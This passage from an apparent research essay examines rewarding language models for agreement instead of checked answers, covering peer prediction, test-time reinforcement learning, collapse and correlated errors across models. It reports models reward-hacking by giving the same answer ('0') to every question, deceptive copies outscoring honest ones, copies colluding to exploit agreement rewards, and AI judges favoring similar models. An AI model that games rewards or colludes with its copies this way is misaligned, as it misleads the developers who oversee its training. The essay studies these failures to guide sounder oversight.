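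A small expert isn't enough to make the method reliable. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, scores correlated at 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct, but with a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16. Correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low, and the correlation was higher, at 0.50 overall, when results were averaged by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so the developer still needs some ground truth.

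All the questions in these experiments had known answers, although the scoring did not use them. Honest models can agree on a known answer because they learned it from similar text. On an open research claim, they may agree on the published finding, whether or not it is true. Shared wording could also distort the scores, because the formula covers all of the text and the answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long. Models that learned to use the same phrases could make one another's answers easier to predict without being more accurate.

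### When several participants deceive

In the training experiment, three of the four participants that supplied answers for scoring were honest. To see why this matters, suppose honest copies of a model say "yes" and deceptive ones say "no". The expert starts at 50% and moves to 80% in favor of whichever answer it reads. Adding up each copy's scores against the other three gives:

| Deceptive copies out of four | Score of an honest copy | Score of a deceptive copy |
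|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −2.75 |
| 2 | −1.36 | −1.36 |
| 3 | −2.75 | 0.02 |

An expert that believes whatever it reads favors the larger group. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues tried all three combinations of honest and deceptive copies among four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored higher once they made up half of the four. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest copies stayed ahead when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

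The theory doesn't settle what would happen under collusion. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium if beliefs differ but the pools of participants and experts are large and varied. Both proofs consider one participant deviating alone. The deceptive copies in the appendix had only received different instructions. Copies trained to raise their joint score would be a harder test.

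### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on test questions without seeing the right answers, using a simpler reward that requires no expert. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in *TTRL* (2025).

1. The model answers each question 64 times.

2. A program treats the most common final answer as correct.

3. The program keeps 32 of the responses for training and gives each one 1 point if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.

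4. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeats.

This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. Single answers from the trained model were also more accurate than majority votes from the original one. On graduate-level science questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while five other models gained between 1 and 5 percentage points.

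The method can work even when many majority answers are wrong. Early in the AIME training, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were the same as if the true answers had been used. The model's mistakes were so scattered that most of them differed from the majority answer and correctly earned no reward. However, most rewards can be correct even when no right answer is rewarded. If 10 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one and 50 give various other wrong answers, 78% of the rewards are correct, but only the 10 responses that share a wrong answer earn points.

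Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used nearly the same reward on a larger set of 17,398 mathematics problems. Accuracy on separate competition problems initially rose about as fast as it did in training with the right answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly increased. The model was writing almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Always giving the same answer earns the highest possible reward because the answers being compared always match.

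A follow-up that shares several authors with *TTRL* explains why training can lock in a mistake. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start with the share p of a model's responses that give the majority answer. If training fully adapted to the reward in each round, the new share would be

kp / (kp + 1 − p),

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how far the developer lets the model move from its previous version. Suppose k is 2, and a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. After four rounds, it gives the wrong answer 91% of the time and the right one only 4%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

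He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Nearly all the settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones led to collapse after about 1,000 training steps. Training on small sets of questions was safer. Shafayat et al. suggest that a model soon settles on an answer to each of 30 problems and then has little left to learn from the reward, whereas with thousands of new problems, the reward keeps pushing it toward giving the same answer to everything. Success on a small set such as AIME is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on a large collection of research claims.

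Average accuracy can also improve while models get worse at individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem while training three models. The models got worse at 21.6% of the problems, all of which they could solve at first, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the improvement came from models answering more consistently on problems they could already solve.

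### Attempts to prevent collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found that training was more stable when they took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. For research claims, the second approach would mean training mostly on claims the models already agree on.

Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one step to the next. Their method, TTRL-Guard, gives less weight to unstable answers, keeps a small reward for common minority answers and often skips problems on which the model has settled after a period of disagreement. For the weakest of their three models, it reduced the share of problems on which the model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%, but a competing method had slightly higher average accuracy (29.6% against 29.2%).

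Collecting more responses from a model, or counting them in a better way, can't reveal that the majority answer is wrong. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of 15 responses is wrong 79% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this error from the chance error of having few samples. They argue that it generally can't be detected without outside information. Their method reduces only the chance error, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons.

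In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a response according to the probability a second model assigns to it, instead of using a vote. This prevents the model being trained from earning rewards just by repeating itself. But it could still learn to write whatever the second model rates as probable, including mistakes that both models would make.

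### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes when they came from different companies.

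People would probably exceed these chance figures too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the reason doesn't matter for scoring. Like the two judges described earlier, two models that are each right on 80% of yes/no questions would agree on 68% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they are instead both wrong on 15% of the questions, they agree on 90%. Someone who assumed independence would infer from that 90% that each model was right about 95% of the time.

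Shared mistakes affect AI judges as well. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they agree than their accuracy alone would predict. Nine judges consistently gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. More capable models also made more similar mistakes.

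Newer models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The gap remained when only one model from each company was included. A scorer who measures how often two models fail together can therefore badly underestimate how often all of them fail together.

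In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome gives every sensible forecast an error in the same direction. But it still limits how much averaging the models' forecasts can help. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, and adding more forecasts with the same correlation can't reduce it by more than 23%.

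### Copies that coordinate without communicating

Copies of one model are even less independent than different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates. On most of the datasets, the errors in two answers had a correlation of about 0.9 if the answers came from the same model and about 0.6 if they came from different models. A model's answers to a question varied independently around its average answer, but that average was often wrong, and asking again didn't change it.

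Copies of a model can also coordinate to exploit an agreement reward. People have to make a plan, or learn one by watching each other as the players in the Halloween game did. Copies with the same parameters and similar instructions can arrive at the same plan separately. During training, they don't have to work out what the others will do, because each update changes all of them at once. A proof that nobody gains by deviating alone therefore offers little protection when all the copies deviate together.

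After 846 steps of training with a majority-vote reward, a small Qwen model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) answered "0" to unrelated science questions. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but still gave 0 as its final answer. All the responses agreed without any messages between them, so each earned the full reward.

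Pairing participants at random helps against small groups of human colluders, but it can't help when every possible partner is a copy of the same model. Banning the answer "0" wouldn't help much either, because the copies could all follow another simple rule, such as the p-value rule described earlier.

### Varied models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested a panel of four models from different companies, each of which solved the problems without seeing the others' work. A single model generated 12 candidate answers to each AIME 2024 problem. The panel's majority picked the right answer for 56.7% of problems, while a vote among the single model's own answers picked it for 36.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points and not significant.

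The advantage depends on how often all four models make the same mistake. This never happened on the AIME problems, where wrong answers can be almost any number. It happened on 3% of the graduate-level science questions and on 14.3% of a broad test with up to ten options per question. A prediction about whether a claim will replicate has only one possible wrong answer, so models that get it wrong all give the same answer.

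These results come from choosing among finished answers. Training the models on their agreement with one another might make them more alike, since each would earn points for giving the others' answers.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. On all ten tests in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, but on that test the selected groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 and left more questions unanswered.

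A large panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

### Private information

An organizer could make the participants less alike by giving each one different evidence, such as a separate part of a dataset. Peer-prediction theory assumes that participants have such private information, but the participants in Qiu and colleagues' experiments all answered the same question without any evidence of their own.

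Giving each model separate data would make their sampling errors independent, but the models would still share what they learned in training. Suppose each model's data gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.10, and all the models know that a published study found an effect of 0.40. If the organizer penalizes the squared difference between two models' reports, models that honestly report their own estimates lose 0.02 on average. If both models ignore their data and report 0.40, they lose nothing.

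With the formula from Qiu and colleagues, an organizer could show the expert the published result before the expert makes its first prediction. A model that repeated the result would then give the expert no new information and score about zero. This removes the reward for copying, but an honest model surrounded by copiers could still lose points, because its answer would make theirs harder to predict.

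### Occasional checks against real outcomes

Checking answers against real outcomes can reveal that a consensus is wrong, which measuring agreement can't do. Shafayat and colleagues found that about 174 problems with known answers, 1% of their total, were enough to show when to stop training. With a sample that size, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so the check can reveal a collapse but not a small bias. It is also easy only when the answers already exist, which is rarely the case for replications.

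A developer can use the same checked claims to correct the scores of many models. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for each pair of model and judge, since a judge may score one model accurately and another far too high. The developer has to repeat the correction after further training, which can change the mistakes that the model and judge share.

Adding checks to an agreement reward doesn't necessarily make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a model has found a flaw in a claim and is 90% sure the claim will fail to replicate, but 80% of the other models say it will succeed. The developer gives 1 point for a correct answer if the claim is checked, and 1 point for matching another model if it isn't. The model's expected score is higher for predicting failure only if the developer checks more than 43% of claims. If unchecked claims score nothing, predicting failure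 is better at any rate of checking above zero.
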